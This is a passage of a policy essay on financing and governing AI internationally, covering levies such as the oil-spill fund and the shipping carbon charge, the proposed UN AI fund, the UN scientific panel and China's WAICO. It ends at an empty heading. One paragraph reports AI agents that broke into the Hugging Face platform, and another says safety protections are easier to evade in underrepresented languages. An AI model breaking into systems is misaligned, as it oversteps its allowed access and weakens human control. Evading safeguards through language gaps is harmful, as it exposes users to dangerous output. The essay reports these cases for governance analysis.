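None of this help depends on a safety commitment. ITU standards are also voluntary, unlike the Radio Regulations. They could still gain some force through the WTO, whose agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their product rules on relevant international standards. If a government followed an agreed test, such as one for AI in medical devices, its rules would be harder to challenge at the WTO. But the agreement covers goods, and most access to frontier models is a service.

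The United States tried to narrow the mandate before the 2026 conference, which met in Doha from 9 to 27 November. In 2022 it had proposed an AI resolution in a joint draft with Canada, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs*. The new US proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the term it pressed on the IMF's members in Bangkok, and prohibited ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. African, Arab and European states, Australia, and a group made up of China, India and Viet Nam offered milder amendments.

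*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the conference agreed to promote secure and interoperable AI, support international standards and help developing countries build skills. The published priorities still mention AI but not governance, regulation or ethics. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, 158 of the 179 states that attended signed the final texts. The ITU restricts access to the provisional version, so outsiders could not yet tell how much of the American wording had survived.

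### An access right for AI

A radio frequency is of little use if neighbouring countries ignore the user's right to it. Most of AI's benefits don't depend on such recognition, since a downloaded model works just as well whether or not other states recognise its owner. Data centres in orbit would depend more on the ITU if they communicated by radio, because its rules cover only radio waves. But SpaceX, which asked American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites as data centres, plans to connect them mainly by laser.

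Recognition would matter more for AI agents, programs that act for people on other people's systems by booking, buying or filing forms. One ITU study group is already working on identity and trust standards for them. If banks, airlines and government offices dealt only with registered agents, an international register could admit agents whose developers tested them and reported accidents, and remove the rest. The register would need staff and computers but no fund to distribute. Its main weakness is that businesses gain from serving any paying customer and may not be able to tell an unregistered agent from a person. A register would also do nothing about secret training runs, which do not need recognition.

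Another possible benefit is mutual recognition of safety tests. A company could test a model once, under an agreed standard, and sell it in every participating country. If a country's testing agency failed an outside review, the others would stop accepting its certificates, and its companies would have to repeat the tests abroad. American and Chinese companies might want this benefit, whereas neither country needs a share of an AI fund. Its value would depend on how many large markets required tests, and few do now. A country with no AI companies would gain little beyond safer products, and would still want money or computing power that neither the WTO nor the ITU can supply.

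## Institutions with revenue of their own: levies and shared taxes

The WTO and the ITU have rules but hardly any money. A few other bodies have income that governments don't have to grant each year, because a treaty or national law requires companies or travellers to pay it. None of these bodies has full taxing power, since states had to consent to each charge before it could be collected, but they come close enough to show how much a secure income helps.

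### Oil companies pay for oil spills

For more than 45 years, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) have paid for damage from tanker spills that the shipowner's liability does not cover (IOPC Funds, *2025 Annual Report*, 2026). The main one, the 1992 Fund, had 120 member states in November 2022 and has "the right to levy contributions" from companies (IOPC Funds, 2023).

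A company must pay if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year. Each year governments decide how much the fund needs, and its staff divide that sum by the tonnes received and bill the companies directly. Governments owe nothing unless they volunteer to pay. National law makes the debt enforceable. In Britain, for example, the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995* makes the importer liable.

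The IOPC Funds (2025) charged £34.5 million for payment by March 2026, of which £8 million was for running costs and smaller claims and £26.5 million was for three large spills. A company that received 10 million tonnes of oil in each of the years used for the calculation would owe about £236,000, or 2.4 pence a tonne, which is less than 0.01 per cent of the oil's price.

The fund collects more when it needs more. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, companies had to pay £75 million in March 2004 for that spill alone. When claims cost less than expected, the fund returns the difference. Between 1996 and 2025 it charged companies about £780 million and gave back about £104 million. No replenishment matches income to need this well, and p, the chance that the benefit arrives, is high.

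The fund also has a limited power to withhold money. If a government is two years behind in reporting its companies' oil, or in making them pay, the fund holds back compensation to that government's authorities until it catches up. Fishermen and hotel owners in the same country still get paid, so the penalty falls on the government that broke the rule. The IOPC Funds' *Measures encouraging the submission of oil reports* (2025) calls these measures effective and mentions several states that fixed the problem. But the measures protect the fund's income, and how carefully a member inspects tankers doesn't affect what it can claim under them.

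Neither the United States, which runs its own spill fund, nor mainland China belongs to the 1992 Fund. The levy works without them because companies owe it on oil received at ports in member countries.

### Carbon credits, airline tickets and seabed minerals

The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with a warmer climate, got its levy from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Rich countries could meet part of their targets by buying credits from projects that cut emissions in poorer countries, and the fund received 2 per cent of most of those credits to sell. The levy's value therefore depended on the price of credits, which fell from roughly €20 in mid-2008 to below 50 cents by the end of 2012. The recession had reduced demand, projects had produced far more credits than anyone needed, and the EU was restricting their use.

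The fund made a total of about $200 million from credits and then had to ask donors for most of its money. Its target is $300 million a year, and it raised around $130 million at each of the climate conferences in 2024 and 2025. The levy gave the fund income that didn't come from donors, but that income depended on the market price of credits. Charging a fixed amount of money per tonne, as the oil levy does, avoids that problem.

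Five governments founded Unitaid in 2006 to make medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria cheaper, and it relies on national levies. That year France began adding €1 to economy tickets within Europe and up to €40 to long-haul tickets in business and first class. Airlines collect the levy at departure, which makes it hard to avoid, and France could introduce it without waiting for a worldwide agreement. The predictable income let Unitaid promise manufacturers large orders, and the price of some children's HIV medicines fell by more than half.

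But only about ten countries followed France, and each government still controls its own levy. For years, French law capped the ticket charge's contribution to international health and climate work at €210 million. In March 2025, France raised the charge on short economy flights from €2.63 to €7.40 in order to reduce its own budget deficit.

The UN's law of the sea treaty declares minerals on the ocean floor beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind". It gives the International Seabed Authority the job of licensing mining there, collecting royalties and sharing them among states. The authority has signed about 30 exploration contracts, but no company has begun commercial mining under one, so it has collected no royalties.

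Seabed royalties might not yield much even if mining began. One proposal would charge 2 per cent of the metal's value at first and 6 per cent later. At the higher rate, a mine that sold $1 billion of metal a year would pay $60 million, or about $350,000 for each of the authority's roughly 170 members, close to what the influenza framework spends per supported country. Companies may also be able to avoid the charge. The United States never joined the treaty, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American licences for the international seabed. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one within a week. Under such a licence it would owe the authority no royalty, though it might struggle to sell to buyers in member states.

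### The charge on ships' emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, came close in 2025 to creating a levy hundreds of times larger than the one on oil. International shipping produces about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and in 2023 the IMO's members agreed to cut shipping's emissions to net zero by around 2050.

More than 60 governments, led by Pacific island states, wanted a levy on every tonne ships emit. The main shipowners' association supported a levy of $20 a tonne, while the islands wanted at least $150. China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, among others, objected that a levy would hurt developing countries' exports and raise food prices. Supporters probably had enough votes to pass the levy but gave it up to secure broader agreement, according to Gabbatiss (2025), in *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards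 net-zero*.

The compromise, called the Net-Zero Framework, sets two targets for how much greenhouse gas a ship may emit per unit of energy. In 2028 the easier target would be 4 per cent below the level of ordinary fuel and the harder one 17 per cent below, and both would tighten every year. A ship would pay $100 for each tonne between the two targets and $380 for each tonne above the easier one, though it could use credits from cleaner ships to avoid the $380 charge. A large ship that burned ordinary fuel, emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2028 and bought no credits would pay about $2.8 million.

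| Part of the ship's emissions | Tonnes | Price per tonne | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the easier target | 4,000 | $380 | $1.52 million |
| Between the two targets | 13,000 | $100 | $1.30 million |
| Below the harder target | 83,000 | nothing | nothing |
| Total | 100,000 | $28 on average | $2.82 million |

A flat levy of $100 would cost the same ship $10 million. Researchers at University College London expected the framework to raise $11–12 billion a year in its first three years. *From Compromise to Consequence*, a study of the plan's effects on the EU, puts the figure for a flat $100 levy at $40–60 billion, and adds that the framework's income would be harder to predict because ships could save up credits.

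Even the lower sum is more than $10 billion a year, Curl's highest estimate for a body that shares AI's benefits. The money would go into a fund that rewards ships using very clean fuels and helps poorer countries with ports, training and the side effects of costlier shipping. But the London researchers thought the rewards alone might take $12 billion to $24 billion a year in the early 2030s, which would leave little for a small island state.

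The IMO denies that this is a global carbon tax, because the payments depend on performance and go to a dedicated fund instead of national treasuries. But its procedure for creating the charge is about as close as a UN agency has come to taxing power. The framework is an amendment to an existing anti-pollution treaty, and two-thirds of the treaty's members who vote can adopt it. The amendment counts as accepted ten months later unless a third of the members object, or members with half the world's shipping tonnage do. It then binds every member that did not formally object, and parliaments do not have to approve the money each year. An objecting country's ships would probably have to pay anyway, since the treaty requires ports not to treat outsiders' ships more favourably than members' own.

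In April 2025 members approved the plan by 63 votes to 16, with the EU, China, India and Brazil in favour. The Pacific islands abstained because they thought it too weak. The American delegation had walked out earlier in the week.

In August, four US cabinet secretaries called the plan a tax "levied by an unaccountable UN organization" and warned other members of retaliation for supporting it (US Department of Commerce, *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*). Just before the October meeting where members were due to adopt the plan, two of the secretaries listed possible penalties, including sanctions on individual officials, extra port fees and visa limits for ships' crews, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* (2025).

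Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year and won by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Some of the 57 had voted for the plan in April, according to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). Some delegates thought the plan would have lost a vote on adoption, while others blamed outside pressure rather than the text. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025), a law firm's analysis, also reports that support weakened amid the threats.

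The pressure continued through 2026. A draft State Department cable, quoted in E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax*, proposed to "end consideration" of the framework before discussing anything else. In May, the State Department took credit for forcing members to negotiate on alternatives without a carbon charge (Pigott, 2026, *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax*). By late November, several delegations were arguing that the treaty could not contain any mandatory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

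Members met again in London and finished on 4 December without voting on the plan. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026), they agreed only on a three-page outline. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that the next talks, in April 2027, will work on a new text based on that outline rather than the approved framework. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a vote could make the rules harder to carry out later.

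The outline is weaker on sharing money. It begins with a single target that splits into two at an unspecified date, and it would let companies invest in cleaner shipping projects and keep the returns, whereas under the framework they would have paid into the fund. A delegate told Carbon Brief (*Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026) that small island states would then be "the last to benefit", since investors would pick profitable projects. Ships would not have to comply before 2030, two years later than planned. At the expected yield, the fund would miss out on $22 billion to $24 billion.

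Most countries still support the two-tier target and the fund, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), and adoption late in 2027 remains possible. But a levy can't be a reliable source of revenue until it is adopted. A small state that registers many ships had to weigh a share of a future fund against near-term port fees and blocked vessels. The American threats affected that choice much as a higher C does in the compliance condition.

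The EU charges for shipping emissions through its own carbon market. Carbon Market Watch's *Lost at sea* (2025) projects that this charge will raise about €10 billion a year once fully phased in, nearly as much as the worldwide plan would. European governments decide how to spend most of the money.

### States collect, institutions coordinate

States collect the global minimum tax themselves. In 2021 some 136 governments, in talks hosted by the OECD, agreed that multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in every country. If a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, that country has the first claim to the missing €10 million. If it doesn't collect the money, the parent company's home country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

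This is clever because a country that refuses to join loses the €10 million to another treasury. OECD economists estimated in 2024 that the tax would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year, and none of it goes to an international body.

The weak point was again the United States, whose companies include many of the largest payers. In 2025 Congress considered a tax on investors from countries that used the fallback rules against American groups. It dropped the idea after the G7 countries promised an exemption, and in January 2026 the wider group of governments agreed to one. Only the country where an American group earned a profit may now charge a top-up tax on it. American companies already pay a minimum tax at home on foreign income, as American officials point out, but that tax is calculated on an average across countries, so a company can offset low taxes in a tax haven against high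 taxes elsewhere.

A companion plan would have come closer to sharing AI's gains. It would have let the countries where customers live tax a quarter of the profits that the world's largest companies earned above a 10 per cent margin. For a company with sales of $100 billion and profits of $30 billion, those countries could have taxed $5 billion of the profit. The treaty to enact the plan could not take effect without the United States, and it has stalled.

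Developing countries, dissatisfied with talks run by a group of mostly rich states, moved the subject to the UN. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted by 119 to 9 to negotiate a tax convention and a protocol on taxing services sold across borders. The United States left the talks at their opening in February 2025, and the texts are due in 2027. The protocol could matter for AI, since a country that put a 10 per cent tax on $1 billion of payments to foreign software and AI companies would collect $100 million. But the convention would not give the UN revenue or protect countries from pressure to drop such taxes. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies, hours before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

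### What a levy on AI could raise

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in a May 2025 Axios interview that perhaps 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue could go to the government for redistribution. He meant a national tax, but if governments passed on the proceeds, each $100 billion of revenue would yield $3 billion, the full target of the UN's AI fund. Proposals that technology platforms donate a percentage of their income, or that AI companies pledge to give away windfall profits, differ from a tax because the companies could stop paying.

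It might be easier to put a levy on chips than on revenue because chips, like oil, are physical and pass through few hands. Nvidia, the largest supplier, sold about $115 billion of data-centre products in the year to January 2025, and a 1 per cent levy on that would be about $1.15 billion. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell one of its more advanced chips to China if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. That is a levy on AI computing power at a higher rate than any UN body would propose, but the money is meant for the US Treasury.

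Electricity is another possible base for a levy. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used 415 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024 and expected them to use about 945 billion in 2030. A levy of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour on all data centres, not only those running AI, would have raised $415 million in 2024 and would raise about $945 million in 2030. By Curl's estimates, this could pay for a body that enforces safety standards but not for one that shares benefits on a significant scale.

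As with taxing power in general, any of these charges would raise p without lowering q for the countries that receive the money. A levy could do more to influence those who pay it. The shipping plan would have charged dirty ships and rewarded clean ones from the same pool, and governments could refund part of an AI levy to developers that pass safety tests. At 3 per cent, a company with $10 billion of revenue would owe $300 million, so a refund of half would be worth $150 million. Curl assumes that an audit costs about $200,000. The collector already holds the money, so q would be low as long as the tests were sound. The refund would reach American and Chinese developers, which a fund for poorer countries does not. Countries with many customers could charge the levy on sales at home without Washington's or Beijing's consent, if they were prepared for the kind of response that Canada met.

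## The United Nations' AI fund and its safety talks

The UN has proposed a Global Fund for AI that would help poorer countries use the technology. Technology companies would donate to it rather than be required to pay a levy. The UN handles this fund separately from its work on AI's risks, which consists of a scientific panel, a yearly dialogue and a summit held in Barbados in November 2026. Both efforts began with the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, and the Secretariat's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies looks after both. Yet under the current plans, a country's actions on safety would not affect how much it receives from the fund.

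### Five tiers of countries

In the Compact, members asked Secretary-General António Guterres for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use and oversee AI. He responded in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), which sorts countries into five tiers.

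| Tier | Name | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI nascent | Unreliable power and internet, few experts, usually no national AI strategy |
| 1 | AI experimenters | Basic computing power in universities or ministries, early trials in health or farming |
| 2 | AI ready | National data centres or computing clusters, some start-ups |
| 3 | AI-enabled | AI in wide use, a skilled workforce, advanced cloud services |
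| 4 | AI developers | Companies that train large models of their own |

The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and spend it over two to four years, mostly on moving countries from tier 0 to tier 1. Private investors rarely lend to countries in these tiers because the returns are too low. Each country would get enough trained people, computing power, data and ready-made models to try AI in its public services, and would write a national strategy. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

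The UN counts 92 members as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If they shared $3 billion equally over four years, each would get about $8 million a year, roughly nine times what the IAEA's technical cooperation provides to the average recipient. If they shared $1 billion, each would get less than $3 million a year. Either amount could pay for training officials and renting computing power, but not for a large data centre.

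### Donations, bonds and debt swaps

Guterres expects governments and philanthropies to provide the core funding. Because aid budgets are tight, he also suggests that a group of large technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of "relevant technology transactions", a phrase he doesn't define. Consumers worldwide spent roughly $6 trillion online in 2024. If every online seller donated at those rates, the total would be $600 million to $3 billion a year. A group that handled a fifth of those sales would give $120 million to $600 million.

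One inspiration for this is the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, which has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. Airlines have to collect that charge, but a technology platform that never joined the group would pay nothing.

AI development bonds would make money available sooner, as the vaccine bonds that help finance Gavi do. Donor governments make legally binding pledges to Gavi's bond program lasting 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells investors bonds backed by these pledges, Gavi spends the proceeds at once, and the donors' later payments go to the bondholders. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

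Bonds do not create new money, however. If donors pledged $150 million a year for 20 years, they would pay $3 billion in all, but investors who wanted a 4 per cent return would pay only about $2 billion for those pledges today. Binding pledges would make the funding more certain, because a new government could not easily cancel them the way the United States cancelled its pledges to the Green Climate Fund. But bonds suit vaccines better than computers, because a vaccine given in the first year may protect a child for life, while chips bought that year would be obsolete long before donors finished paying for them.

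In a debt swap, a creditor government cancels a loan, and the debtor spends an equivalent sum on AI. A country that owed $40 million would spend it on computers and training at home instead of sending it abroad. This benefits a country that has been repaying its debts, but a government that had already stopped paying would have to find $40 million it was not spending before.

### What the fund would pay for

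Guterres suggests that the AI fund release money the way the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. The Global Fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. Countries design their own programmes, independent experts review them, and the Global Fund pays as the countries reach agreed targets. For AI, the targets would be "specific AI capacity milestones". Guterres gives examples when discussing debt swaps: a minimum amount of computing infrastructure, a set number of trained AI professionals, and a national strategy finished on time.

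The fund could therefore withhold money from a country that built too slowly, but it would not impose any safety requirements. Guterres treats safety as something a better-equipped government could pursue for itself, for instance by writing risk-based guidelines for industry. His closest statement to a condition is that donated services such as computing credits should follow the recipient's own strategy and "shared normative commitments", which he does not specify.

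A country that concealed a serious AI accident would be as likely to receive its grant as one that reported it. In the compliance condition, (p − q) × B > C, q would therefore equal p, and the left side would be zero however large the fund is.

Some of the milestones would also be easy to meet without much practical change. Guterres notes that many countries with an AI strategy have no clear plan for carrying it out, so a fund that paid for strategies might mainly get documents that countries don't act on.

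### The $3 billion target

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, the top of his range. He called it less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That is true of companies with more than $300 billion in revenue, such as Amazon and Alphabet. Early in 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta told investors that they would together spend more than $300 billion that year, mostly on data centres and chips, which is more than 100 times the fund's target.

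The sum is much larger relative to the UN's own finances. Raised over two to four years, it would cost donors $750 million to $1.5 billion a year, or 22 to 43 per cent of the UN's regular budget for 2026. In October, members' unpaid dues to that budget equalled nearly half the fund's target. The fund would be separate from that budget, so it could not pay the UN's staff. Governments that are behind with their compulsory dues are unlikely to make generous voluntary contributions, and some that have paid in full may feel they have already done their part.

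By early December 2026 the General Assembly had not decided to create the fund, and no government or company appeared to have publicly pledged money to it. The UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, marks the Assembly's request as completed because Guterres submitted his report on time. In July 2026 he promised to set out proposals "soon" for helping countries share in AI's rewards, according to a United Nations transcript. In late November the fund was still only his proposal, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News story. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to find the donors.

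Guterres's 2025 report had warned about this kind of delay. Governments at an African summit that year had resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund, and he observed that several such announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. Even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from it or from other recent schemes.

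### The scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue

The work on risks has progressed further, partly because it costs less. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted in August 2025, set up its two main parts. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or employer. They publish a summary report each year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter briefs when they think them necessary. Military AI is outside their remit.

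The resolution asks the Secretariat to support the panel and the dialogue "within existing resources", although the Secretariat has been cutting thousands of posts. The resolution also encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, for instance by paying for delegates from developing countries to travel. Relying on these contributions could become awkward if AI companies paid for much of the work, but the resolution requires that they be public.

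Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN has no power to review or approve the panel's findings, according to its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The release introduced the panel's first brief, on OpenAI agents that had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The panel concluded that stopping the agents gave no assurance that humans could control more capable ones.

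In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in its first general report, the *Preliminary Report*, that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel also noted that governments need evidence before they act but may be too late once the evidence is clear. Two countries hold roughly 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026).

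The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before, which is a strong argument for holding such talks at the UN.

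The dialogue produced no commitments. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found growing agreement. Delegates broadly agreed that AI holds promise if governments weigh it against the risks, that gaps in computing power and skills need sustained investment, that human rights and children need protection, and that nobody can govern AI alone. The four points do not mention inspecting frontier models or limiting their development. The Assembly assigned the dialogue seven subjects, including safe AI and capacity gaps, but did not ask delegates to trade progress on one for progress on the other.

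At the next dialogue, in May 2027, the co-chairs will try to negotiate "common understandings" among governments. The Center on International Cooperation notes that admitting everyone gives the process its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything substantive.

### The American refusal and the Bridgetown summit

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Guterres opened by asking for a multilateral framework to manage AI's risks. President Lula da Silva of Brazil called for rules on AI and large technology companies. President Trump then dismissed international control of the technology as a "globalist scheme", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He promised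 that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely.

*Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were on their way to the UN to ask for the oversight that Trump was rejecting. The next day the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned members that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States had made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, but outside the UN.

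Guterres went ahead with a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, which he hosted with Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados. Its organisers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, and planned no negotiated outcome, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Countries would use the proposed framework to build their own safety systems. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described it as neither a treaty nor regulation.

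At the summit, Guterres urged members to agree on the framework within a year. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for every country to put these into practice. This help comes closest to linking the UN's safety work with its work on sharing AI's gains, but it does not make other support conditional on safety.

According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. A closing statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asked donors to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

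The leaders in Bridgetown who spoke of conditions wanted to impose them on companies. Mottley agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off foreign AI models in an emergency, and called this "a condition of the sale". President Macron of France said in a video message that companies should accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, signed by 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders, before they get access to markets. This position makes sense for countries that buy AI but do not build it. Barbados alone is too small a market to force a frontier company to do anything, but the EU is large enough.

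### The case for keeping the two apart

A poor country could fairly object that safety conditions would punish it for a danger it did not create. No country in tier 0 can train a frontier model, and two countries hold nearly all the relevant computing power. Developing countries made the same objection about the IAEA's nuclear help. Poor countries are also poorly equipped to cope with other countries' mistakes. Gill, citing the World Bank, said that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

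Conditions on these countries might also achieve very little. Malawi or Haiti would give up nothing by promising not to train dangerous frontier models, so C would be close to zero and they would readily sign. The promise would not make the world safer, because neither country was going to train such models.

Withholding AI help would not hurt countries much either, if the panel's second brief is right. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the brief explains that countries can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build narrower ones. They can also build a useful language model for a modest sum from open models, rented computing power and local data. No UN fund could take these options away, and China's new AI organisation and American export programmes may offer others.

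Tying grants to the panel's findings could also politicize the panel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes that bodies of this kind need both political acceptance and freedom from political influence. If a country could lose its grant because of a panel finding, governments would care much more about who sat on the panel and less about whether its members knew the subject.

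Finally, a linked deal can fail as a whole. The United States opposes global rules on AI, so tying the fund to such rules would give it a reason to oppose the fund too. The WTO's members lost a reform plan this way when they tied it to digital duties. But this argument is weaker because keeping the fund separate doesn't seem to have helped it. Nobody seems to have offered any money in the 17 months since Guterres proposed it.

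### The case for joining them

Donors might pay more readily for something that also protects them. An AI-assisted attack can pass through a badly defended country on its way to a rich one, so a rich government has its own reason to pay for a response team in a poor one. Unless it hopes to sell something there, it has no comparable reason to pay for a national AI strategy.

Experts in a discussion summarised by KAS, a German political foundation, went further and argued that countries cannot govern what they lack the capacity to build. That is an exaggeration, since most governments license aircraft and medicines they could not make. But governments do need people who can read a test report and recognise a bad one, and a fund could pay to train them.

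The panel's second brief gives a more specific reason. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that AI models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that in some of them users can get around a model's safety protections more easily. Someone who wants dangerous instructions may succeed by asking in a language the developer hardly tested. Native speakers can find such gaps far more cheaply than engineers in California can. A country whose experts tested models in its own languages would get safer products for its people and give developers information they need and mostly lack.

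As with the influenza framework, poorer countries would have something to bargain with, but their position would be weaker than Indonesia's was with its virus samples because a developer can hire speakers of most languages.

A grant for testing would also avoid much of the unfairness. A fund could pay a country to run a testing and incident response unit and report what it found, much as the ozone fund paid factories to replace their equipment. For example, a unit of 20 people costing $100,000 each would need $2 million a year, so 92 units would cost $184 million a year. Over four years that is about $740 million, or about a quarter of the $3 billion target. If a unit stopped reporting, the fund could withhold the next payment, and the country would lose money meant for that unit, not for its clinics. The value of q would be low because the money pays for the safety work itself.

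Access to the regional computing pools could also be conditional, since their operators could cut off anyone who broke the rules. An operator could require users to identify themselves and declare unusually large training runs, as a university computing centre might. Few people would consider that an unfair burden, and it would apply to rich users too.

None of this would constrain the American and Chinese companies whose models worry the panel most. A fund for poor countries could offer them only better test results and perhaps customers. The conditions that Mottley and Macron want on sales would affect these companies directly, but governments would have to enforce those conditions themselves and would not need a UN fund to do it.

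Governments that want to combine the two efforts have several chances in 2027. The dialogue in May falls halfway through the year that Guterres allowed for agreeing on the framework. At the session that opens in September, the Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, in which it first asked for both the financing options and the safety talks. It may also decide then whether to continue the panel and the dialogue.

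## China's AI organisation and national AI export programmes

Governments that do not want to wait for the UN's $3 billion fund can already turn to China for training, turn to the United States for chips and data centres, or download capable models for free. Any institution that made its help depend on safety commitments would have to compete with these offers.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will be based. The signatories included China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa, but no major Western democracy. Eight more states, including Iran, Viet Nam and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign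 Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* cites a Chinese estimate that these 37 members have nearly half the world's people and land. On UN population figures, they have closer to 40 per cent of the world's people, more than two-fifths of whom live in China.

China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). China was the first member to do so, and its foreign ministry now counts 38 founding members, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Four months after the signing ceremony, the ministry was still describing WAICO as an organisation in preparation.

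SESEC explains that a Council will make WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. The Council may admit observers and set up working groups, and any state may join WAICO. The organisation is supposed to build AI skills in developing countries, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work on AI.

Veronika Blablová of the Slovak think tank CEIAS notes in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little is known about WAICO's funding or how it will work. Published accounts of the agreement mention no scale of dues. If China covers the costs, WAICO could avoid the arrears that trouble the UN, because China gains enough from the organisation to pay for it alone. But WAICO would then depend on China's goodwill, as the WHO's programmes depended on Washington's.

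President Xi Jinping made the concrete promises in a speech the day after the signing. China will provide 5,000 training places over five years, set up AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and give 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system, according to Fortune (2026). That is 1,000 training places a year, or about seven for each of the 134 countries in the G77. If a place cost $10,000, all 5,000 would cost $50 million, less than 2 per cent of the UN fund's target.

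Some of the training also predates WAICO, including courses for South-East Asian, Central Asian and Arab countries (World Internet Conference, 2026). Blablová thinks WAICO is mostly a container for such bilateral activities. Training courses do not provide the wider access to advanced models and computing power that Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, requested at the Shanghai conference (Caixin Global).

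### What WAICO members promise about safety

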